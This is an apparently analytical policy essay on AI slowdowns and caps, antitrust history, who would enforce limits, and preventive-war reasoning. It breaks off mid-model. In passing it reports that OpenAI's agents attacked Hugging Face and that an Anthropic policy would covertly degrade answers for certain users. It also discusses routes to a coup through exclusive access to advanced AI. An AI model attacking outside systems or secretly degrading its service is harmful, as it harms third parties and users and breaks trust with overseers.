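Companies some way behind the leaders have the most to lose from a slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argues that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model at the start would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly argues that a slowdown the large companies arranged privately would "lock in the advantage" of those that already have the most compute, money and customers.

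Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, says that rivals unable to compete by making better products might have to sell themselves to a leader or close. The AI search company Perplexity advises scepticism towards companies that ask for regulation protecting their own market position. Both Cohere and Perplexity would gain commercially if only the leaders had to slow down, so their statements deserve some scepticism too.

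Bellamy is right about a freeze that stops every developer where it is, but his argument does not apply to a cap on how capable models may be. If the law banned only models better than today's best, a developer six months behind could keep improving until it caught up. The leaders could not offer anything better, so they would find it harder to charge more than their rivals. Open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones, would add to the pressure on prices.

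The Sanders and Casar bill would both spread power and protect today's leaders. Anyone could keep training models below 10²⁵ operations during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3 model is below that limit and that GPT-5 used nearly seven times the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, a developer that stayed just under the limit could match GPT-5 after about 10 months, or after about 21 months if it fell threefold a year. Matching the best models of late 2026 would take longer.

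But a developer with a model slightly above the line, and six months behind the leaders, would have to stop work on it, while the leaders could keep selling what they had already released. Such a pause would be hardest on the companies in the middle, which are often the most likely to challenge a leader. The same problem arises when a company outgrows its exemption and suddenly has to pay for everything the rule requires. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would help.

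Other critics think the leaders want weak rules rather than strict ones. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve its own interests. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026. According to Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, it would have overridden some state laws and stopped the federal government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei's second essay argues for nearly the opposite, with regulators able to block models and states free to pass stricter laws.

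According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is happening in the open, before a public that distrusts the industry. His point applies to the essays, which anyone can read and criticize, but less to the draft bill, which the public saw only because someone leaked it.

### The lawsuit over a private slowdown

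On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all the other paying subscribers in the country.

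Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object only to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object if a company slows down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that they also accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

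Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Plaintiffs are more likely to struggle to prove that an agreement exists. Praise for an essay from three executives is weaker evidence than a contract or a private meeting, and hiring outside evaluators does not in itself slow anyone down.

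The harm to subscribers is also uncertain. They would wait longer for better models, but if companies moved compute from research to customers, as Larsen and Dean propose, subscribers might immediately get faster service and higher usage limits.

The suit's strongest point is that companies that jointly control the pace of research could also favour their own products, while outsiders would have no vote and little information. A law would at least let smaller companies and the public argue about the terms beforehand, though it would give someone in government the power to block models.

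### Would power concentrate faster without a slowdown?

Critics usually compare a slowdown with today's market, where trailing companies are a few months behind the leaders and new models appear constantly. Those conditions might not last if AI takes over more of the research. Altman and Brockman want many companies to succeed rather than a race with a single winner, but competition alone may not produce that result.

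The Straits Times reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In the earlier calculation, a follower six months behind a leader with a four-month doubling time trailed by a factor of 2.8. If AI's help cut the leader's doubling time to two months, and the follower took six months to reach the same speed-up, the gap would grow to a factor of 8. A rule that prevented the speed-up would keep it at 2.8.

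Followers can often buy access to AI that is nearly as good as the leader's, so they may speed up sooner than that. The danger is greatest when a developer keeps its best model to itself. Amodei's waiting period could help, because the leader could sell its new model during the 60 to 90 days but not use it for its own capability research. If the terms of sale allowed it, exempt companies could use the model for their research before its developer did. They couldn't do this if the developer delayed the release.

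A percentage cap would do little to help small companies and might drive some out, but it would make it harder for any one large developer to pull far ahead of the others. That tradeoff may be bad for ordinary competition. It looks better for preventing irreversible power, because four or five large rivals can still expose and resist one another, while a single winner would have no rival of its own size. The advantage disappears if the surviving companies cooperate too closely, which is a good reason to take the antitrust suit seriously.

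The year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain is longer than the American lead, so China would overtake the United States if it carried on at full speed. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese developers to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible while they are behind, but the effect would end once they caught up. An American slowdown therefore seems more likely to bring the two countries level than to give China a long lead straight away.

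None of these caps would do much to prevent a takeover from inside a government. Some could make one easier, because the government could buy some of the extra capacity for running existing models.

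## Did acting early work against earlier private monopolies?

Governments have dealt for more than a century with private companies that looked impossible to dislodge. American authorities sued some of them decades after they became dominant, and acted against others while a new technology was still taking shape. These cases give some support to acting early, but what the authorities imposed seems to have mattered at least as much as when they acted.

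| Company | Disputed position or conduct began | Suit | Outcome | What the outcome imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 1880 | 1906 | 1911 | Breakup into 34 companies |
| Bell System (AT&T) | Telephones: decades earlier; transistors: 1947 | 1949 | 1956 | Free patent licences, ban on entering other industries |
| IBM | 1960s | 1969 | 1982 | Nothing |
| Microsoft | About 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | Rules on conduct, access to technical information |
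| Google (search) | 2005 | 2020 | 2025 | Limits on exclusive contracts, data sharing |
| Meta | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | Nothing |

### What late action achieved

Standard Oil controlled roughly 90 per cent of American oil refining by about 1880. When the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, its share had already fallen to about 64 per cent, partly because other companies had developed new oil fields in Texas. John D. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received stock in every successor company, and many of those companies at first kept to their own regions. It is therefore hard to know how much of the later competition the breakup caused.

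The Microsoft case moved faster but still came too late to help Netscape, whose web browser could have let programs run on any computer. The government accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows operating system from that threat. A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000. An appeals court threw out the order a year later but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. The settlement that followed required Microsoft to stop punishing computer makers that promoted competing products and to give rivals the technical information they needed to work with Windows. By then Netscape had lost most of its users. Windows remained dominant on personal computers, and the serious challenges to Microsoft came from the internet and later from smartphones.

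The growth of Google's lead in search is documented in much more detail. In 2005 Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default search engine in Apple's browser, and it later made similar deals with phone makers and wireless carriers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues the government's side but draws mostly on the trial court's findings. Google's share of American searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020. By 2021 it was paying its partners $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

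Those deals brought in users, whose clicks showed Google which results were useful. Better results then attracted more users and advertisers, and the advertisers' money paid for the next round of deals. Google trained one of its ranking tools on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect the same amount. A former Google executive founded Neeva, a search company that could answer 60 per cent of queries without outside help. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not get good distribution.

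Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. His final judgment of December 2025 runs for six years, according to Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google may pay to be the default search engine, but its partners must be free to choose another each year. It must give qualified competitors some of its data on users' behaviour and a single copy of certain data from its search index. For five years it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its queries in the first year and a smaller share each year after that, which gives it a reason to build its own index.

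Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban the payments altogether. He accepted that a ban might stimulate competition, but worried that it would harm browser companies and phone makers that had come to rely on Google's money, as whole industries had come to rely on cars in Collingridge's example.

Delay also weakens the legal case for a strong remedy. American courts want better evidence that illegal conduct caused the dominance before they order something as drastic as a breakup. After twenty years, it is hard to tell how much of Google's lead came from its contracts and how much came from good engineering. Mehta did not require an exact division, but he found the link between the contracts and Google's dominance too weak to justify a forced sale of Chrome. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another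 judge, Leonie Brinkema, likewise declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered Google to connect its advertising tools to an open industry standard and let publishers take their data elsewhere.

Both sides have appealed in the search case. Google says that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department wants to ban Google from paying to be the default but has dropped its request for the sale of Chrome. Dreid (2026) reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that the states that joined the suit argue that, without the ban, Google can use its past gains to buy future defaults. At the end of October 2026, 21 years after Apple signed its exclusive deal with Google, Judge Mehta expressed concern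 that preparations for the remedies were still dragging on, according to Koenig (2026) in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*.

The government did worse in its case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let the company, then called Facebook, buy the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, then sued over both purchases in December 2020. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025, by which time Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the FTC lost because it could not prove that Meta currently holds a monopoly, regardless of how much power it had when it made the purchases. The FTC has appealed, and maintains that Meta bought companies that Meta itself had identified as serious threats. The appeals court will hear both the Google and Meta cases in January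 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

The Meta ruling can support arguments both for and against acting early. TikTok's success suggests that Meta's position was never secure, so blocking the purchases may have been unnecessary. But an independent Instagram might have become a strong rival years before TikTok did, in which case users missed years of competition that no court can now restore.

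Late action can work if it is drastic enough. The US government first tried to break up AT&T in 1949 but did not separate it from its local telephone companies until 1984. Over the next decade, competitors such as MCI and Sprint took a large part of the long-distance market.

### The Bell decree of 1956

That first attempt produced the best evidence on early action. AT&T's Bell System owned or controlled 98 per cent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies.

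The Defense Department relied on Bell's laboratories for military research and lobbied against breaking up the company. The attorney general eventually asked Bell to propose concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In January 1956 the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

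The decree came late for telephones, which Bell had dominated for decades, but early for the transistor, which Bell's researchers had invented in 1947. Most of the companies that would build an industry on the transistor did not exist yet.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains the method and gives detailed figures. The researchers counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Inventors had to cite Bell's patents even when they could use them for free, so the citations give a rough count of the inventions that built on them.

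The study compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had been cited equally often before the suit. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate. In 1955, the year after Bell offered to license its patents, other companies began citing them more often than the comparison patents. The decree increased other companies' citations to Bell's patents by 17 per cent between 1955 and 1960, adding 0.020 citations a year per patent to the roughly 0.115 expected without it.

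Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more often, and large, old companies about 6 per cent more. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had agreements to share patents with Bell, and their citations did not increase. This makes it unlikely that citations rose simply because Bell's areas of research had become more popular. The study puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, on the generous assumption that none of them would have existed without the decree.

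The study found no increase for the roughly 42 per cent of Bell's patents that were most useful for telephones and telegraphs. Competitors could now use these patents for free, but they had almost no customers because Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made.

This is not a clean test of early against late action. The telephone industry was older than the electronics industry, but Bell also controlled the telephone industry's customers, and Watzinger and colleagues attribute the difference to that control. They also can't separate the effect of the free patents from that of the ban on expansion, which let start-ups use Bell's inventions without fear of competition from Bell. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, considered the antitrust suit one of the most important events in the history of the commercial semiconductor industry.

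Bell's inventors built on their own patents slightly less often after compulsory licensing, but not by enough to cancel the gains elsewhere. Opponents of compulsory licensing usually warn that a company will do less research if it has to give away the results. One that has to recover its research spending in an ordinary market might cut back much more than Bell, a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its costs.

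### The case for waiting

IBM made most of America's large computers when the government sued it in January 1969. The Justice Department dropped the case thirteen years later. By then Digital Equipment Corporation and others were selling smaller computers to customers who did not need an IBM mainframe, and personal computers were spreading. Breaking up IBM might have cost a great deal to address a problem that was already going away.

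But the suit may have helped to weaken IBM even though it never reached a verdict. A few months after the government filed it, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its machines, which made room for independent software companies. The threat of a breakup probably contributed to that decision. Power in computing did not stay dispersed for long after IBM declined. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and 16 years after dropping the IBM case, the government sued Microsoft.

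An authority can therefore make two opposite mistakes. It can act against a dominance that would have faded by itself, or it can wait until it can no longer undo one that lasts. Let *q* be the probability that the dominance would last, *F* the cost of acting unnecessarily and *W* the cost of waiting wrongly. If early action works, it has the lower expected cost when

*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, or *q* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

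If acting wrongly and waiting wrongly do equal harm, the authority should act when the dominance is more likely than not to last. If waiting wrongly does nine times as much harm, a probability above 10 per cent is enough.

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that courts should worry more about acting unnecessarily than about failing to act. If courts leave a monopoly alone, its high profits attract competitors, but nothing similar corrects a bad legal precedent. Easterbrook thought that *W* was usually small. Supporters of early restraint on AI think it could be enormous, and we can't tell from the history of Standard Oil and IBM whether they are right.

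Market share alone is poor evidence of which mistake is more likely. Standard Oil and Google both reached about 90 per cent, but Standard Oil's share then fell for years, while Google's was still rising in 2020. What happens to capable newcomers is better evidence. TikTok reached a huge audience despite Meta's size, whereas Neeva built a working search engine but could not reach enough people. A company's spending on keeping rivals out is also evidence. Google may well have the best search engine, but its willingness to pay $26.3 billion a year suggests that it didn't expect quality alone to keep all its users.

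Even with such evidence, it is hard to prove what would have happened in a more competitive market. In 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a consumer lawsuit claiming that Google's default deals had held back innovation. According to The Legal 500, the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Companies in fast-changing markets can use this uncertainty. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) advises them to collect evidence that past market shares do not predict future competition. That is a good argument if the market really is changing quickly, but a company whose lead is growing quickly can also make it.

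### Competition cases that reach AI

The same problem has come up in the Google search case. Mehta saw generative AI companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance, so he allowed those planning to compete in search to receive Google's data and search results. He also extended the limits on exclusive contracts to Google's own AI products. He let the payments continue partly because AI companies had more money to compete with than earlier search companies did. The U.S. Department of Justice sees the same companies as a reason to act quickly, because Google could use its monopoly profits to defeat them before they are established. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports the department. Monika Schnitzer, one of the researchers who studied the Bell decree, is among the economists behind it.

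How much the remedy will help AI companies depends on details that are still unsettled. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee of technical experts overseeing the remedy said Google could share its search results with AI companies but block their use for "grounding". Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answers on. A company could then use Google's results to offer a search engine, but probably not to make its chatbot more accurate.

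Authorities have been more cautious about acting against the investments that tie AI developers to large technology companies. The Justice Department initially wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025 because of possible unintended effects on a developing industry. It asked for advance notice of future investments instead. That month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained enough control to allow a merger investigation. An FTC staff report had warned in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff.

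These decisions avoided the first mistake but ran some risk of making the second. The request for advance notice was a sensible compromise because it would have let officials examine each new deal before the companies became difficult to separate. The FTC had that opportunity with Instagram but did not use it.

The measures with the best record either gave competitors access to something they needed or kept a dominant company out of a new market. A cap on AI capabilities does neither. It might let competitors catch up with the leader's models, but they would still have to find their own chips, data and customers. If the government had limited the quality of Google's search results in 2010, Google would still have had its contract to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

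Opening access could speed up AI development, which is a drawback for anyone who also wants it to slow down. Bell's free patents helped many companies invent more, and Google's data may do the same for AI developers. If OpenAI qualified for that data, the remedy against Google would strengthen another powerful company. Companies that tried to arrange a slowdown among themselves could break competition law, as the subscribers suing four developers claim those developers already have. A cap would therefore probably have to come from legislation, while competition authorities worked separately to keep chips, data and customers within reach of smaller companies.

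## Who would enforce a limit, and who would check the enforcer?

Any limit on AI needs someone who can find and stop forbidden projects. An agency able to stop every large training run would control something that all AI companies, and eventually most other organisations, depend on. An early limit could therefore create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent, and it might be a worse one, because the agency would have police and an army behind it.

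### Control over a resource everyone needs

Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but they accept a serious risk that central authority over large clusters would concentrate control over computing, which is still fairly widely spread. They describe chips that carry a digital licence and slow down or stop working unless the regulator renews it. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), suggests licences for a fixed amount of training or inference. If each licence covered only a small amount, the regulator could switch off a model already in use by withholding the next one.

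A government could use the same switch against a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on those chips. Hackers could also try to seize control of the switch.

Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if AI became powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, restricting the models themselves could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. Nora Belrose opposed a pause partly for a similar reason in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose doubted that governments could ever agree on a worldwide pause, and argued that if they did, the global institutions needed to enforce it would bring too great a risk of permanent tyranny.

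Belrose does not argue for this claim in detail, but falling compute requirements suggest how it could happen. According to Sastry and colleagues, renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million in early 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the same capability would cost about $3.7 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. If it fell tenfold a year, the cost would be about $100,000. An agency still trying to prevent such runs would eventually have to inspect universities and small businesses as well as a few rich companies.

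Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city with ordinary materials. Protection would require policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance, and global governance strong enough to keep states from defecting. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to watch. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

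Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system, but he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are unimportant. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection would require.

An agency could still inspect the largest AI clusters without watching ordinary people, because few of the world's chips are data-centre AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The fear of a surveillance state is therefore a weak objection to a cap of a few years on the biggest training runs, but a much stronger one to a permanent ban on a capability that keeps getting cheaper.

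### How an enforcer could abuse its position

A government could exempt its own military and intelligence agencies from a limit. The European Union's AI Act already exempts military AI. The government could easily defend such an exemption on grounds of secrecy, because an inspector's report on a military data centre would be valuable to foreign intelligence. But the exempt data centres would also be the ones that matter most for a takeover from inside the state.

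Inspectors would also learn companies' secrets. Sastry and colleagues point out that competitors and foreign rivals who know how much compute went into a model can work out how much they would need to spend to copy it. An official could pass such information to a favoured company, and the victim might never find out. Chips might one day report only whether a training run obeyed the rules, which would give officials much less information to leak.

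Licensing would let officials reward their friends. The Trump administration has already permitted chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that Google, Apple and Meta donated to the president's ballroom, and that the big technology companies need him for government contracts. These companies would have even more reason to please him if he could stop their research.

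Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), expects security agencies to draw out their tests and return calls a few days late. In a fast-moving market, a series of small delays could make a company lose its lead, even if officials never refused it anything outright.

Emergency powers may also outlast the emergency. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, and they never reopened. An AI limit could likewise become permanent if the law required developers to prove that a new model was safe, since nobody may know how to prove it. The agency would also have little reason to announce that the danger had passed, because its budget would depend on the danger.

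### Control without a law

Leicht argues that the American government has begun to take control of frontier AI without clear legal authority. Officials told developers they wanted a say in decisions affecting security, and developers complied because they feared something worse. The government stopped Anthropic from widening access to its restricted Project Glasswing and had OpenAI delay its GPT-5.6 models. When officials felt left out, they imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

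An executive order has since asked the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to define which models concern national security. The order also sets up a nominally voluntary system that gives the government access to new models for about four weeks before release. In August the administration refused to publish its framework for deciding who may use the best models.

Leicht sees a ratchet in these events. After a shock, officials overreach, and protests then force them to give up some of the new control but not all of it. Few people object at the time because each step responds to a real danger. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, as a late, hurried law that gave the executive more power. Leicht doesn't want AI left uncontrolled, and he expects governments to lock down much of it whatever their critics say.

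In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he put the country's intelligence chief in charge. One of the three vice chairs comes from the Pentagon and another runs the FTC, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. The Justice Department created its own task force in November.

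MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton says Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and that he is considering requiring companies to report security incidents. That would be a modest rule, and so far the task force's job is to coordinate and recommend. Its membership suggests that intelligence and defence officials would have a lot of influence over any tougher system.

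### Would it be safer to have no enforcer?

The industry could try to police itself. Amodei's first essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, much as supervisors do in some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks have these supervisors only because the law requires them and backs that requirement with heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

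Leicht is more hopeful about outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Leicht thinks an intelligence agency would probably have done worse. Karpf's objection still applies if the company chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. A law could require companies to admit evaluators. It could also fund the evaluators through a levy on the whole industry and bar them for some years from joining a company they had inspected.

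Companies already decide who may do what with their models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic changed course after researchers protested. Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed it had the right to make this decision.

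If nobody restrains AI, such decisions could pass to even fewer people. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that concentration of power in a few entities, or in the AI itself, could be the "default path" because stronger models need ever more computing power and money. Critics of restraint should therefore compare an enforcer with that future as well as with today's market. If, as before, the risk of lasting concentration is 20 per cent when nobody acts and a limit would halve it, the limit still reduces the overall risk as long as the enforcer adds less than 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk an enforcer adds, but it is surely higher for a world authority that lasts for decades than for a national cap that lasts two years.

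A public agency is also easier to challenge than a company. Voters can remove the government that runs it, and courts can overturn its decisions. But a government, unlike a company, can arrest its critics, so this reply is convincing only where elections and courts still work. Leicht's account strengthens the reply in one respect, because if governments will take control anyway, refusing to pass a law leaves them acting without legal limits.

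### Safeguards and their weak points

The usual first safeguard is a law that says exactly what the enforcement agency may do. Sastry and colleagues want the law to define which controls the agency can use, what information it can demand and from whom. Officials then couldn't invent a new requirement to punish a company they disliked. But any fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date, so Sastry and colleagues also recommend a review at least once a year. If the agency could change the threshold by itself, it would regain much of its discretion. Requiring the legislature to approve each change would prevent this, but the legislature might not act in time.

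Leicht would accept an imperfect law now because waiting gives the executive time to gather more power. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte that provides for independent evaluators.

A narrow scope protects people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices, small clusters and chips not meant for AI. But as dangerous models take less compute to train, the agency has to either widen the scope or leave out dangerous models trained on smaller clusters.

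Courts can correct an unfair decision, but often too late. The Google search case took about five years from the government's suit to a final judgment. Even a developer that won its appeal after one year could already have lost its customers. Secrecy makes an appeal harder, because a company can't easily answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. Leicht adds that once information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim only they are qualified to judge it.

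In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to spread authority over AI among several institutions that check one another, but they acknowledge that their proposals rely on liberal democratic institutions.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which puts the burden on those who want to keep it. Legislators may still renew the power or make it permanent, as Congress did in 2006 with most of the PATRIOT Act surveillance powers that had expiry dates. A fixed end date also encourages developers to stockpile chips to use once the limit ends.

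Hardware controls could require approval from several independent key-holders. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large job only after every key-holder had signed it cryptographically, and they compare this to nuclear-weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. Aguirre mentions a version in which only a certain number of the key-holders must sign.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose each of five key-holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of making the wrong decision.

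| Signatures needed | Chance of allowing a run they should block | Chance of blocking a run they should allow |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures makes a dangerous run very unlikely, but it gives each key-holder a veto that a government or company could buy or abuse. Vetoes also divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Requiring three of five looks much better, but only if the key-holders are independent. If one president can dismiss three of them, that president in effect controls the decision. Key-holders also need to know enough about a run to judge it, so each one is another possible source of leaks.

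The most important safeguard against a takeover from within is to apply the limit to the state's own projects too. This is probably also the hardest safeguard to enforce, since the inspectors and the army may answer to the same president. It would help to have legal protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors chosen by the legislature who have security clearances and a right to enter military sites. But these measures would not reveal a secret data centre if everyone involved kept quiet.

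### Stopping projects or running them

An enforcer that only blocks projects is less dangerous than one that also builds AI. Aguirre concedes that limits on chips would amount to something like nationalising computation, but considers this far safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

An agency that enforces a limit but has no advanced models of its own can't use AI to replace soldiers and officials. Denying others a capability doesn't give the agency that capability. An enforcer with its own AI project, however, could keep its rivals at the limit while it moves ahead. If its models doubled in capability every four months, they would be eight times as capable as its rivals' models after one year and 64 times as capable after two. It would then have exclusive access to advanced AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list among the routes to a coup, and the law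 would prevent anyone from catching up. It could also copy useful ideas from the companies it inspected.

Governments have previously put one agency in charge of both developing and regulating a technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency up in the 1970s, partly because of the conflict of interest.

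A single public project run by many countries could end the race between them, and its staff would understand the technology better than outside inspectors. Aguirre warns about nationalised AI but endorses "A Narrow Path", a plan to put all frontier development under one international body. Such a project might be safe while its members watched one another closely. But whoever gained control of its computers and staff would have the best AI in the world and no competitor.

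An agency that can only block AI development could still end up with similar power. It could reject every application except those from one friendly company, or the government could use emergency laws to take over a developer it had already weakened. Applying the same published test to every applicant would make favouritism easier to spot. Inspectors need some computing power to test models, so the law would have to stop them from using it for capability research.

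The American system already mixes the two roles. The NSA helps decide which models need government attention, and as an intelligence agency it has an obvious use for models that can break into computers. Leicht wants civilian agencies to keep some of this work. CAISI already tests models and could do much of it, though it would need access to some classified information about threats.

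## Why do states confront a rising rival early, and what followed?

No national regulator has authority over a foreign government that rejects its limits. A state that fears a rival's future power can negotiate with it, cut off something it needs, or fight while the odds are still good. Political scientists have worked out why negotiation can fail even when both sides would lose by fighting. History offers no simple guide to what a state should do then. Britain and France waited while Germany grew stronger, the United States put early pressure on Japan, and the Second World War followed in both Europe and the Pacific.

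### Why a rising state's promises are worth little

Both sides lose lives and wealth in a war, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that understand this still fight. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may find a settlement that suits them both now, but there is no court or police force above them to punish whichever one breaks it later.

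A rising state has good reason to promise not to exploit its future strength, because the promise might save it from attack while it is weak. Once it is strong, it has little reason to keep its word. The declining state would like to accept the promise, but both sides know it would be worthless, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of influence over the United States, which relied on oil, without ever invading the United States itself. Two governments may fight for this reason even if each knows exactly what the other wants and they agree about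 which of them is stronger.

Germany's leaders reasoned partly in this way in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and they expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was strong enough to pursue one. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the fear did make them more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI.

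### A model with two periods

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods. A war costs each side *c* whenever they fight it, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.8, but its chance falls to 0.3 in the second period. War now is worth

0.8 × 2 − *c* = 1.6 − *c*.

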